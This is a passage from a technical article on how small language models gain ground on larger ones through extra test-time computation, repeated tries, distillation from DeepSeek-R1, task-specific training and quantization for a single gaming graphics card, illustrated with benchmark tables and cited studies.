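A model with 70 billion parameters that answers in 1,000 tokens uses $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ floating-point operations. The smaller model needs more than twice as much computation per answer. It would have to answer in fewer than 8,750 tokens to use less than the larger model.

The formula also underestimates the computation needed for long answers, because it leaves out most of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this omitted work takes about 12% of all computation at 4,000 tokens, 35% at 16,000 and more than half at 32,000. At 16,000 tokens, the actual computation is therefore about one and a half times what the formula gives.

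On a home computer, the smaller model may still be the only one that fits. In four-bit form it takes up 4 gigabytes, while the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35, too much for a gaming card with 24. But even with memory that delivers 546 gigabytes per second, the smaller model takes almost two and a half minutes to generate 20,000 tokens.

### Many tries at one question

A model can also use test-time compute by trying the same problem several times. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

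$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try has a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. At 1% per try, it needs about 220 tries to reach 89%, and if it has no chance of solving the problem, more tries don't help.

Two models with the same average score of 20% can therefore gain different amounts from repeated tries. A model with a 20% chance on every question will, on average, answer 89% of them correctly at least once in ten tries. A model with a 40% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest will reach about 50%, and further tries will add almost nothing.

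Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among the ten. In programming, tests can often do this. In other fields, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer, but that fails if one wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show how much it matters to recognise good solutions. A version of o1 with extra training in programming generated many solutions to each problem and could submit 50. It scored 213 points when the 50 were selected using tests and a learned scoring function, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and relied on the contest's own scoring to identify the good ones, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

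### A small model against one fourteen times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison between using a larger language model and giving a smaller one more test-time compute. They tested a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition problems from MATH. The larger model answered each problem once.

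The smaller model used extra computation in two ways. In one set of tests, it revised its answer repeatedly. In the other, it explored many partial solutions, and a second model's scores for each step determined which solutions to continue. Because ordinary models were bad at revising, the researchers gave the small model special training for it. The trained model still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system needed a way to pick the best answer from the series.

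For a fair comparison, both models had the same total budget for training and use. Suppose the larger model has $M$ times the parameters, and let $R$ be the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number of tokens in its training text. By the usual approximations, the smaller model can write $k$ times as many tokens as the larger one for the same total compute:

$$k = M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

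The second term is the training compute that the developer saves by choosing the smaller model. The less the model gets used, the more of that saving is available for each answer. With $M$ at 14, the three cases in the study work out as follows:

| Use relative to training ($R$) | Tokens the small model can write for each token of the large one |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

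Snell and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the small model solved them without help. With repeated revision and light use ($R = 0.16$), the small model scored 21.6% higher than the large one on easy problems, in relative terms. On medium problems with $R = 0.79$, it scored 3.5% higher. On hard problems with heavy use ($R = 22$), it scored 37.2% lower. The researchers conclude that training compute and test-time compute are not interchangeable one for one.

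A person who downloads a published model is in the position of the heavy user, because someone else has already paid for the training. For that person $k$ is 14. At a ratio close to that, the small model kept its advantage only on easy problems. The small model would still be the better choice on a device that can't hold the large one.

The comparison favours the small model in two ways. The large model got no extra test-time compute, although it might have used it just as well. The researchers also sorted the problems by difficulty using 2,048 answers to each, and left that computation out of the budget.

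Later studies report even larger differences in size. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, the same 500 problems, by searching through partial solutions whose steps a second model scored. The best search method depended on the model searching, the model scoring, and the difficulty of the problem. The scoring model also takes up memory, so the whole system needs more memory than the 1-billion-parameter model alone.

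Extra tries can also replace longer training. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) stopped training early and compensated with more computation per answer, which saved up to 92% of the training compute at the same accuracy. According to the mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), this exchange should be worthwhile only if the system is good at scoring answers and the task is easy enough.

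### Where the gains level off

Snell and colleagues tested a single model family on mathematics before o1 came out. In December 2025, Prucs and colleagues compared 19 open-weight models on five benchmarks and counted the computation behind each answer, including attention. Accuracy rose steeply with computation at first, then levelled off, and it did so sooner on easy tests than on hard ones.

The same pattern appears in their scores for individual models. Alibaba publishes separate versions of some Qwen3 models, one for ordinary answers and one for long reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B has three effort levels:

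| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 50.0% | 52.0% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 76.7% | 63.1% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary | 53.3% | 63.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 83.3% | 71.7% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 43.3% | 55.0% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium effort | 56.6% | 68.6% | 95.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 80.0% | 70.7% | 95.4% |

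On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20B gained nothing from high effort after medium. On GPQA Diamond it gained two points, and on AIME it gained 23.

With long reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched the ordinary answers of a model more than seven times its size on GPQA Diamond and easily beat them on AIME. Using the small model this way saves memory but not computation, because the larger model has only about 3 billion active parameters and so needs less computation per token.

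Reasoning helped the larger Qwen3 about as much as the smaller one. The gap between them narrowed from 11 points to 9 on GPQA Diamond and widened from 3 to 7 on AIME. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the researchers ran each model once, so one problem is worth more than 3 points and the AIME result could be due to chance. Within this family, reasoning reduced the size needed for a fixed score, but it did little to narrow the gap between small and large models when both reasoned.

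Prucs and colleagues also report that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often match models above 30 billion while using less computation. The largest models in their tables have about 30 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't extend to much bigger ones. It also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other improvements. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B beat Google's Gemma 3 27B by 14 points on GPQA Diamond, but the ordinary version was already 3 points ahead.

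Some of their scores are far below the ones the developers published. For example, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 34% on GPQA Diamond in their tests, but its published score is 69%. Score differences between models from different developers may therefore partly reflect the test conditions.

In 97% of the models, wrong answers took more computation than right ones. A model that can't solve a problem often continues until it reaches its length limit, which makes a small model more expensive to run on problems that are too hard for it.

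### Which problems extra computation can solve

Extra computation can replace size when a model has the knowledge it needs, sometimes finds the right answer, and can recognise that answer or work it out step by step. Competition mathematics meets all three conditions, and o1 made its largest gains there. Snell and colleagues chose it because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge. On MMLU, which relies more on knowledge, o1 scored less than 3 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4o had less room to improve on MMLU, but o1 also eliminated a smaller share of GPT-4o's errors there, less than a quarter compared with 87% on MATH.

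Epoch AI found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models. Reasoning models gained little on a creative-writing test or on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so tasks that gain little from reasoning may make up a larger share of ordinary work than of benchmarks.

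A weaker model can gain more from reasoning than a strong one on the same task. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models had to identify which meaning of a word a sentence used. Higher reasoning effort raised the accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, a small model, from 77.0% to 84.3%, but added only 0.6 points for GPT-5.5. Even with that gain, GPT-5 Nano scored more than 10 points below GPT-5.5 at its lowest effort setting.

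Long tasks need a minimum amount of computation. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, recorded the fewest tokens that any of 11 leading models used to solve each of 289 software and cyber tasks. That minimum rose with the time a human needs for the task, although individual tasks varied widely. Short answers are therefore not a reliable way to keep a small model's costs down on long tasks.

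Matching another model by writing longer answers can also take many more tokens, even when it works. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement in automated experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 matched GPT-6 Astra's default performance only at its two highest effort settings, and wrote 14 to 23 times as many tokens to do so. Anthropic's cheaper models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, improved steeply with effort but didn't reach that level at any setting.

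## DeepSeek-R1: passing a large model's reasoning to small ones

OpenAI kept o1's parameters and most of its training method private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that scored about as well as o1 on mathematics. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that it had trained on reasoning generated by R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company made the smaller models and compares this method with training a small model by reinforcement learning. The journal *Nature* published the work later that year, according to Nature Asia (2025).

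### The large model and its 800,000 samples

DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters. At first it trained the model only with reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers. After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers had become much longer.

This version, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, using both readable examples and further reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

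Partway through training R1, DeepSeek had an unfinished version write several answers to each of a large set of problems and kept only the correct, readable ones, about 600,000 samples of reasoning. Another 200,000 samples cover writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and come partly from the data DeepSeek had used for V3. Mathematics and programming make up three quarters of the full set. The average maths sample is about 6,100 tokens.

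DeepSeek then trained six published models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on these samples, making two or three passes through them. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. The samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so three passes come to 13 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that is less than 0.1% of the text Meta had already used to train the base model.

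### Scores by size

DeepSeek reported these scores for single answers. For AIME and GPQA Diamond, it averaged the scores from 64 attempts at each question, which gives steadier results than a single run. LiveCodeBench tests models on programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion (Qwen) | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
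| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 8 billion (Llama) | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, 14 billion (Qwen) | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 70 billion (Llama) | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% | 36.2% |
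| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student is about a twentieth the size of R1 and scores within 10 points of it on every test. It also outscores DeepSeek-V3, which is as large as R1 but had no comparable reasoning training.

The 32-billion-parameter student needs far less memory than R1 but only slightly less computation per token, because it uses all of its parameters for each token, while R1 uses only 37 billion of its own. The 70-billion-parameter student does almost twice as much computation per token as R1.

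The students also learned to write long answers, so a small student can use as much computation per answer as a much larger model that writes short answers.

Scores drop quickly below 14 billion parameters, especially outside mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 70% of R1's score on AIME. It keeps about half of R1's score on GPQA Diamond, after subtracting the 25 points that guessing would give each model. The larger drop on GPQA Diamond could be because science questions make up only about 1% of the training samples, or because the benchmark depends more on stored knowledge.

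The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on mathematics. DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model this small beats the best closed models, but neither of those two is a reasoning model. The student also scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and about half as high on LiveCodeBench.

Some of the scores are also uncertain. The 14-billion-parameter student scores 48% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table, but DeepSeek reported 59%. The two sources do agree on the 32-billion-parameter student.

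Repeated attempts help these students much more than they helped GPT-4o. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each AIME problem 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, higher than R1's score for single answers. If all answers are the same length, generating the 64 answers takes about 12 times as much computation as one answer from R1.

### One base model, two ways of training it

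A 32-billion-parameter model might have scored just as high by learning to reason through its own reinforcement learning, without a teacher. To test this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, using problems in mathematics, programming and science.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter base | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
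| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The directly trained model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size at the time. The distilled model scored higher than the directly trained one on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME.

The amount of reinforcement learning doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek trained the small model for more than 10,000 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. That is over 5 million attempts, compared with 800,000 samples for the distilled model. R1-Zero, which started from a larger base model, did much better with about the same number of steps and the same number of attempts per step, reaching 77.9% on AIME.

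The two runs differed, however, in their maximum answer length. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the limit to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy jumped. The 32-billion-parameter model kept the lower limit throughout. The distilled model may also write longer answers than the directly trained one. If so, test-time compute would account for part of its lead.

DeepSeek had even less success with smaller models. Early in the project, it tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

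A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, went better. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before o1 and so could not have learned from the published answers of reasoning models. Small models can therefore gain from reinforcement learning, but the 7-billion-parameter student, which had a newer base model, still scored far higher, at 55.5%.

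*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation. It compared the distilled 7-billion-parameter student with its base model and with a version of that base trained by reinforcement learning, measuring the share of problems each solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The student solved clearly more problems than the base model, however many attempts each had. The study concludes that current reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base can already do.

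This may be because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model produces itself. A small model therefore cannot learn a kind of solution it never finds, but a teacher model can supply that solution in writing. The evidence comes from one distilled model, though, and its training set was unusually large.

DeepSeek's experiment shows that a gain first obtained at large scale can reach a model a twentieth of the size. The smaller model did not achieve that gain on its own with the training budget and method DeepSeek used. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

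### How distillation works

DeepSeek used the simplest form of distillation, training on written answers. The student reads a problem $x$ and the teacher's answer $y$, one token at a time. At each step, training makes the token that the teacher actually wrote more likely. The loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_S$ is the probability the student gives to a token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. This needs nothing from the teacher except text, so the two models can come from different companies and divide words into tokens differently. The developer can also discard wrong answers before training starts. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), training on long written solutions has become the main way to pass reasoning to small models.

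Written text hides much of what the teacher computed. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% as the next word, "therefore" 30% and all other words 10% together. If it then writes "so", a student that sees only the text never learns that "therefore" would also have been a good choice. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match all these probabilities:

$$\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

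Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. Each position in the text now carries more information. In the simplest version, both models have to use the same tokens.

Both of these methods train the student on text that the teacher generated. When the student works alone, it makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and then has to continue from text that its training never covered. A third method avoids this by having the student generate the answer. The teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to generate each token in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities for those tokens towards the teacher's.

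This resembles reinforcement learning because the student learns from its own attempts, but the feedback is much more detailed. For a 6,000-token attempt, reinforcement learning usually provides one score, based on the final answer, while the teacher scores each of the 6,000 tokens. The teacher also does less work than in the other methods, because processing an existing answer is faster than generating a new one.

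### When a teacher is worth its cost

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers at Apple fitted a formula that predicts the student's performance from the total compute and how it is divided between student and teacher. They describe the work as the largest controlled study of distillation they know of. They found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only under two conditions.

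Distilling a large model into a small one is more efficient than ordinary training only under two conditions. First, the compute or text used for distillation must stay below a threshold that depends on the student's size, because with enough text, ordinary training does as well without a teacher. Second, the teacher must already exist or its developer must have further uses for it, because training a large model just to distil it once wastes compute.

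R1 clearly meets the condition about the teacher, because DeepSeek wanted the large model for its own sake and used it to train six students. The threshold is harder to apply because Apple's work compares distillation with ordinary pre-training, while DeepSeek distilled R1 into models that were already pre-trained.

Nearly all of the compute goes into training the teacher. By the usual approximation, pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter student for three passes over the samples takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than one five-thousandth as much. Divided equally among the six students, the teacher's pre-training comes to $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP each, about three quarters of what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

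Passing on R1's reasoning is cheap once R1 has been trained. DeepSeek estimates that turning V3-Base into R1 cost $294,000, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Creating the samples accounts for only $10,000 of that. Because R1 is open-weight, other developers can use it as a teacher without paying to train it.

### Students that are too small for their teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that the benefit of long reasoning depends on the student's size. They trained ten models from the Qwen and Llama families on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. Each student learned once from long solutions by a reasoning model and once from short solutions by an ordinary model of the same size. These are the average scores of the Qwen students on five maths tests:

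| Student | After long solutions | After short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Among the Llama students, the effect of long reasoning also changes from negative to positive between 3 and 8 billion parameters. At least in this experiment, the gain from long reasoning therefore grows with model size, and the smallest models do worse with it.

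The strength of the teacher mattered less. When Li and colleagues replaced a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one, the 0.5-billion-parameter student improved by 3.5 points, but the scores of the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students changed by less than a point. Larger students did better with the larger teacher.

The researchers suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher. In support of this, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. They also found that the words that became more likely after training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but". A small student can pick up these habits without learning to correct its mistakes.

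DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from long reasoning and scored 28.9% on AIME, which seems to contradict these results. The difference may be that its base model was specialised in mathematics and that it was trained on about a hundred times as many samples.

The testing method may also matter. Li and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next token, and limited answers to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek found that this makes reasoning models repeat themselves more often, so it sampled tokens at random instead. It also allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The stricter conditions probably hurt the students that had learned to write long answers, so their true disadvantage may be smaller than the table shows.

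Li and colleagues also found that mixing long and short solutions was a partial remedy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 when one fifth of the solutions were long and the rest short, compared with 43.4 when all were short. Taking one fifth of the solutions from a large teacher and the rest from a small one worked equally well.

Later methods mostly continue in this direction. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* reviews training plans that progress from short, easy solutions to long, hard ones, and others that use the same teacher with its reasoning switched on and off. Another approach blends a teacher that reasons at length with one that answers directly, and students usually learn best from an intermediate blend. The paper also cites evidence that even a small amount of long reasoning can sharply reduce a small student's scores, so the right mixture remains uncertain.

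Students have also improved with newer teachers and base models. In May 2025 DeepSeek used an updated R1 to train a student from Qwen3-8B. Epoch AI lists this student at 61% on GPQA Diamond, one point below the 32-billion-parameter student from January. Model size fell fourfold in about four months, compared with the reduction of about 2.3 times that the densing law would predict.

This result fits Byrnes's argument that a better teacher lets a smaller student match an older, larger one. But the base model had also improved. Alibaba's own reasoning version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had scored 60% a month earlier without DeepSeek's help, so much of the new student's score may have come from Alibaba's training.

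### Small models trained for one task

A small model can match a large one much more easily if it only has to do so on a single task. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested this on relation extraction. The model reads a sentence in which two names are marked and chooses their relation from a fixed list, for example that a person works for a company.

The researchers trained five open-weight models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 labelled examples. Each run took less than a day on one gaming graphics card. They compared the small models with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were given the list of relations but had no training for the task. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a relation or names a wrong one.

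| Model | Average F1 on seven general tests |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained for the task | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained for the task | 0.828 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.662 |

The prompts for these two small models included two worked examples each, while the prompts for the large models included none. The examples don't explain the lead, because a version of the Llama model trained and tested without them still scored 0.821. On two tests with literary and biographical texts, the best small model averaged 0.833, compared with 0.578 for GPT-5.4.

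Christou and Tsoumakas stress that the small models are not stronger in general. The large models ran at their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no extended reasoning, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the official label exactly. Each dataset has its own labeling conventions, and the small models had been trained on thousands of examples of them. On one of the two literary tests, an older OpenAI model wrote the labels, so the score partly measures agreement with that model.

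The result also depends little on recent progress in language models. RoBERTa, an older and much simpler model, also beat both large models after training for the task. On TACRED, one of the seven tests, the best small model scored 0.71 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.53. Two other older systems have published scores of 0.71 and 0.73. Those scores are only roughly comparable because the systems received extra information about the names, but small models from before the current generation could evidently do this task well.

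Labelled examples can make up for a model's smaller size in this task because the sentence usually contains the information, and the model only has to learn which of a limited number of labels applies. A general test such as GPQA Diamond covers many subjects, and the model must already have the knowledge to answer. In the clearest comparison by size, between Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, the larger one did no better on the general relation tests. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's student with 7 billion parameters scored 15 points higher than the one with 1.5 billion.

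Even within one task, models trained on both general and literary texts scored two to three points lower on average than models trained for just one of them.

Task-trained models can also fail when the prompt changes slightly. Without worked examples in the prompt, one 3-billion-parameter model often used labels from the wrong dataset and averaged only 0.28. Another wrote out its reasoning instead of giving a label and scored zero. Training and testing both models with two examples in each prompt solved the problem.

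## Frontier scores on one gaming graphics card

When compressed, a model the size of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student fits on a single top gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI studied how far models that fit on one such card trail the best models of any size, and found an average lag of 6 to 12 months, depending on the measure.

### The lag on four measures

The study covers open-weight models that fit entirely in the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card of the time, first the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and later the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record scores of these small models and another to the best scores of all models. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines.

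| Measure | What it reflects | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The first three results are not independent, because the index (compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis) includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The lag was longer in user votes, as one would expect if developers tune small models to benchmarks. But small models were also catching up in the votes, where their ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best models.

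### What fits in the memory

A model's memory needs are easy to estimate:

$$\text{memory} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8} + \text{stored context} + \text{overhead}$$

Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits each, so a 40-billion-parameter model takes up 80 gigabytes. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical of four-bit versions, so the same model takes up 21.6 gigabytes.

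The stored context consists of intermediate results for every token so far, which the model keeps to avoid recomputing them. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and another 2 for overhead. That brings the total to about 31 gigabytes, just within the RTX 5090's 32. By the same calculation, the RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion parameters.

Long answers lower these limits. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the stored context to about 16 gigabytes. The RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, and the RTX 4090 for about 11 billion.

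Newer models can need much less memory for context. A user named Hessling ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 5090 with a 65,536-token context. The model's file was 19 gigabytes and total memory use was 22.1 gigabytes, so context and overhead took only about 3 gigabytes.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs without changing its number of parameters, and moderate compression seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that it had distilled from a larger one. According to Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline*, the model needs 64 gigabytes at full precision. A version for 32-gigabyte cards loses 0.2% in accuracy, and one for 24-gigabyte cards loses 1%.

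Stronger compression can lower accuracy further. Bonsai 2 27B is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B that restricts each compressed parameter to one of three values. Its file is 7.2 gigabytes, or about 2.1 bits per parameter. Bartlett (2026) reports in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* that Bonsai got 12 of 47 cases right on his own small test, while the four-bit version got 19.

Quantization also can't keep shrinking models year after year, because going from 16 bits to 4 leaves little to remove. Epoch AI compiled existing scores and did not run the compressed models on a gaming card, so home users may get slightly lower scores than its table shows.

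A mixture-of-experts model such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B needs memory for all 35 billion of its parameters, about 19 gigabytes at four bits, because each new token may use different experts. Only 3 billion parameters are active for each token, so it reads only about 1.6 gigabytes per token. The RTX 5090 can read 1.8 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. At that rate, the card could generate at most about 1,100 tokens per second with the mixture-of-experts model and about 106 with a 17-gigabyte model that uses all its parameters. Real speeds are lower, and Hessling measured an average of 55 tokens per second for the slightly larger file.

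Some software gets around this limit by predicting several tokens at once. This raised Muse Glimmer's speed on an RTX 5090 from 75 to 233 tokens per second.

Someone whose graphics card has limited memory may still prefer a model without experts. Epoch AI points out that such a model outperforms a mixture of experts with the same total number of parameters.

### Scores on GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2025

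Epoch AI's table shows when a model with at most 40 billion parameters first equalled the score of a leading model on GPQA Diamond:

| Leading model | Score | First small model to match it | Score | Parameters | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 31% | Phi 3 Medium (April 2024) | 33% | 14 billion | 10 months |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 47% | Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | 47% | 33 billion | 7 months |
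| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54% | QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) | 56% | 33 billion | 5 months |
| o1-mini, high effort (September 2024) | 62% | DeepSeek's 32B student (January 2025) | 62% | 33 billion | 4 months |

Qwen2.5 32B also matched Claude 3 Opus on MMLU-Pro, where both scored 70%. But it was too large for the gaming cards of 2024 by Epoch AI's own limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090. The first model within that limit to reach 47% was Microsoft's Phi 4 in December, almost ten months after Claude 3 Opus. So part of the progress in what people can run at home comes from a larger card.

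Phi 3 Medium matched GPT-4 with nearly 130 times fewer parameters, if the leaked size of GPT-4 is right. The densing law's 3.3-month doubling predicts only about a ninefold reduction over those ten months. Counting from GPT-4's original release in March 2023 raises the prediction to 17-fold.

Part of the discrepancy comes from GPT-4's design. The densing law tracks record-setting models, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 used its parameters especially efficiently. The gap in active parameters is only about 16-fold, which is close to the prediction from March 2023, though this may be a coincidence.

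The test also separates weak models poorly. Both scores are close to what guessing would give, and with only 198 questions, chance can easily move a score by 3 points. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 30%. Counting that as a match for GPT-4's 31% would make the reduction 225-fold instead of 130-fold.

Users rated Phi 3 Medium lower than GPT-4 on LM Arena, at 1,201 against 1,275, so they would prefer GPT-4 about 60% of the time. The first small model in the table to pass GPT-4's rating was Google's Gemma 2 27B in June 2024, with 1,286. By that standard, the reduction was about 67-fold and took a year.

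The choice of test also matters for later models. In January 2025, the smallest model in the table with at least 61% on GPQA Diamond was DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. By August, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B had reached 61% with about 4 billion parameters. The parameter count needed for that score fell eightfold in just over six months, twice the reduction the densing law predicts.

On MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scored 52%, while DeepSeek's student scored 74%. The smallest model to reach 74% had about 15 billion parameters in January and 8 billion in August, so the size needed for that score fell by less than half. The exact ratios are uncertain because some of these scores come from developers' own tests, which tend to give slightly higher results.

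### Models of one size from Mistral

All but the first of the small models in these comparisons with leading models have about 33 billion parameters, and two of them are reasoning models. Some of their progress may therefore come from longer answers. A series from the French company Mistral makes this easier to examine, because the four models have 24 billion parameters each and came out within six months:

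| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 46% | 66% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | 45% | 66% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | June 2025 | 51% | 68% |
| Magistral Small, a reasoning model | June 2025 | 64% | 75% |

Magistral Small scores 19 points higher than Mistral Small 3.1 on GPQA Diamond, and none of that rise can come from additional parameters. Mistral Small 3.2 gained 6 points without long reasoning, probably because of changes in training, though a difference that small could partly be chance.

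Magistral Small scored 13 points higher than Mistral Small 3.2, a model of the same size released ten days later. The gap is the combined effect of longer answers and the extra training that taught Magistral Small to reason. The comparison can't separate the two, because Mistral Small 3.2 never had that training.

Ord attributed 63% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on GPQA Diamond to longer answers. If the same share applied here, longer answers would account for about 8 of the 13 points and training for about 5. But the share may be different here, because Ord's figure comes from another company's model.

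The advantage was smaller on MMLU-Pro, at 7 points. A card that can hold one of these models can hold any of them, but the reasoning model needs more time and more memory for context.

### The same parameters with reasoning on and off

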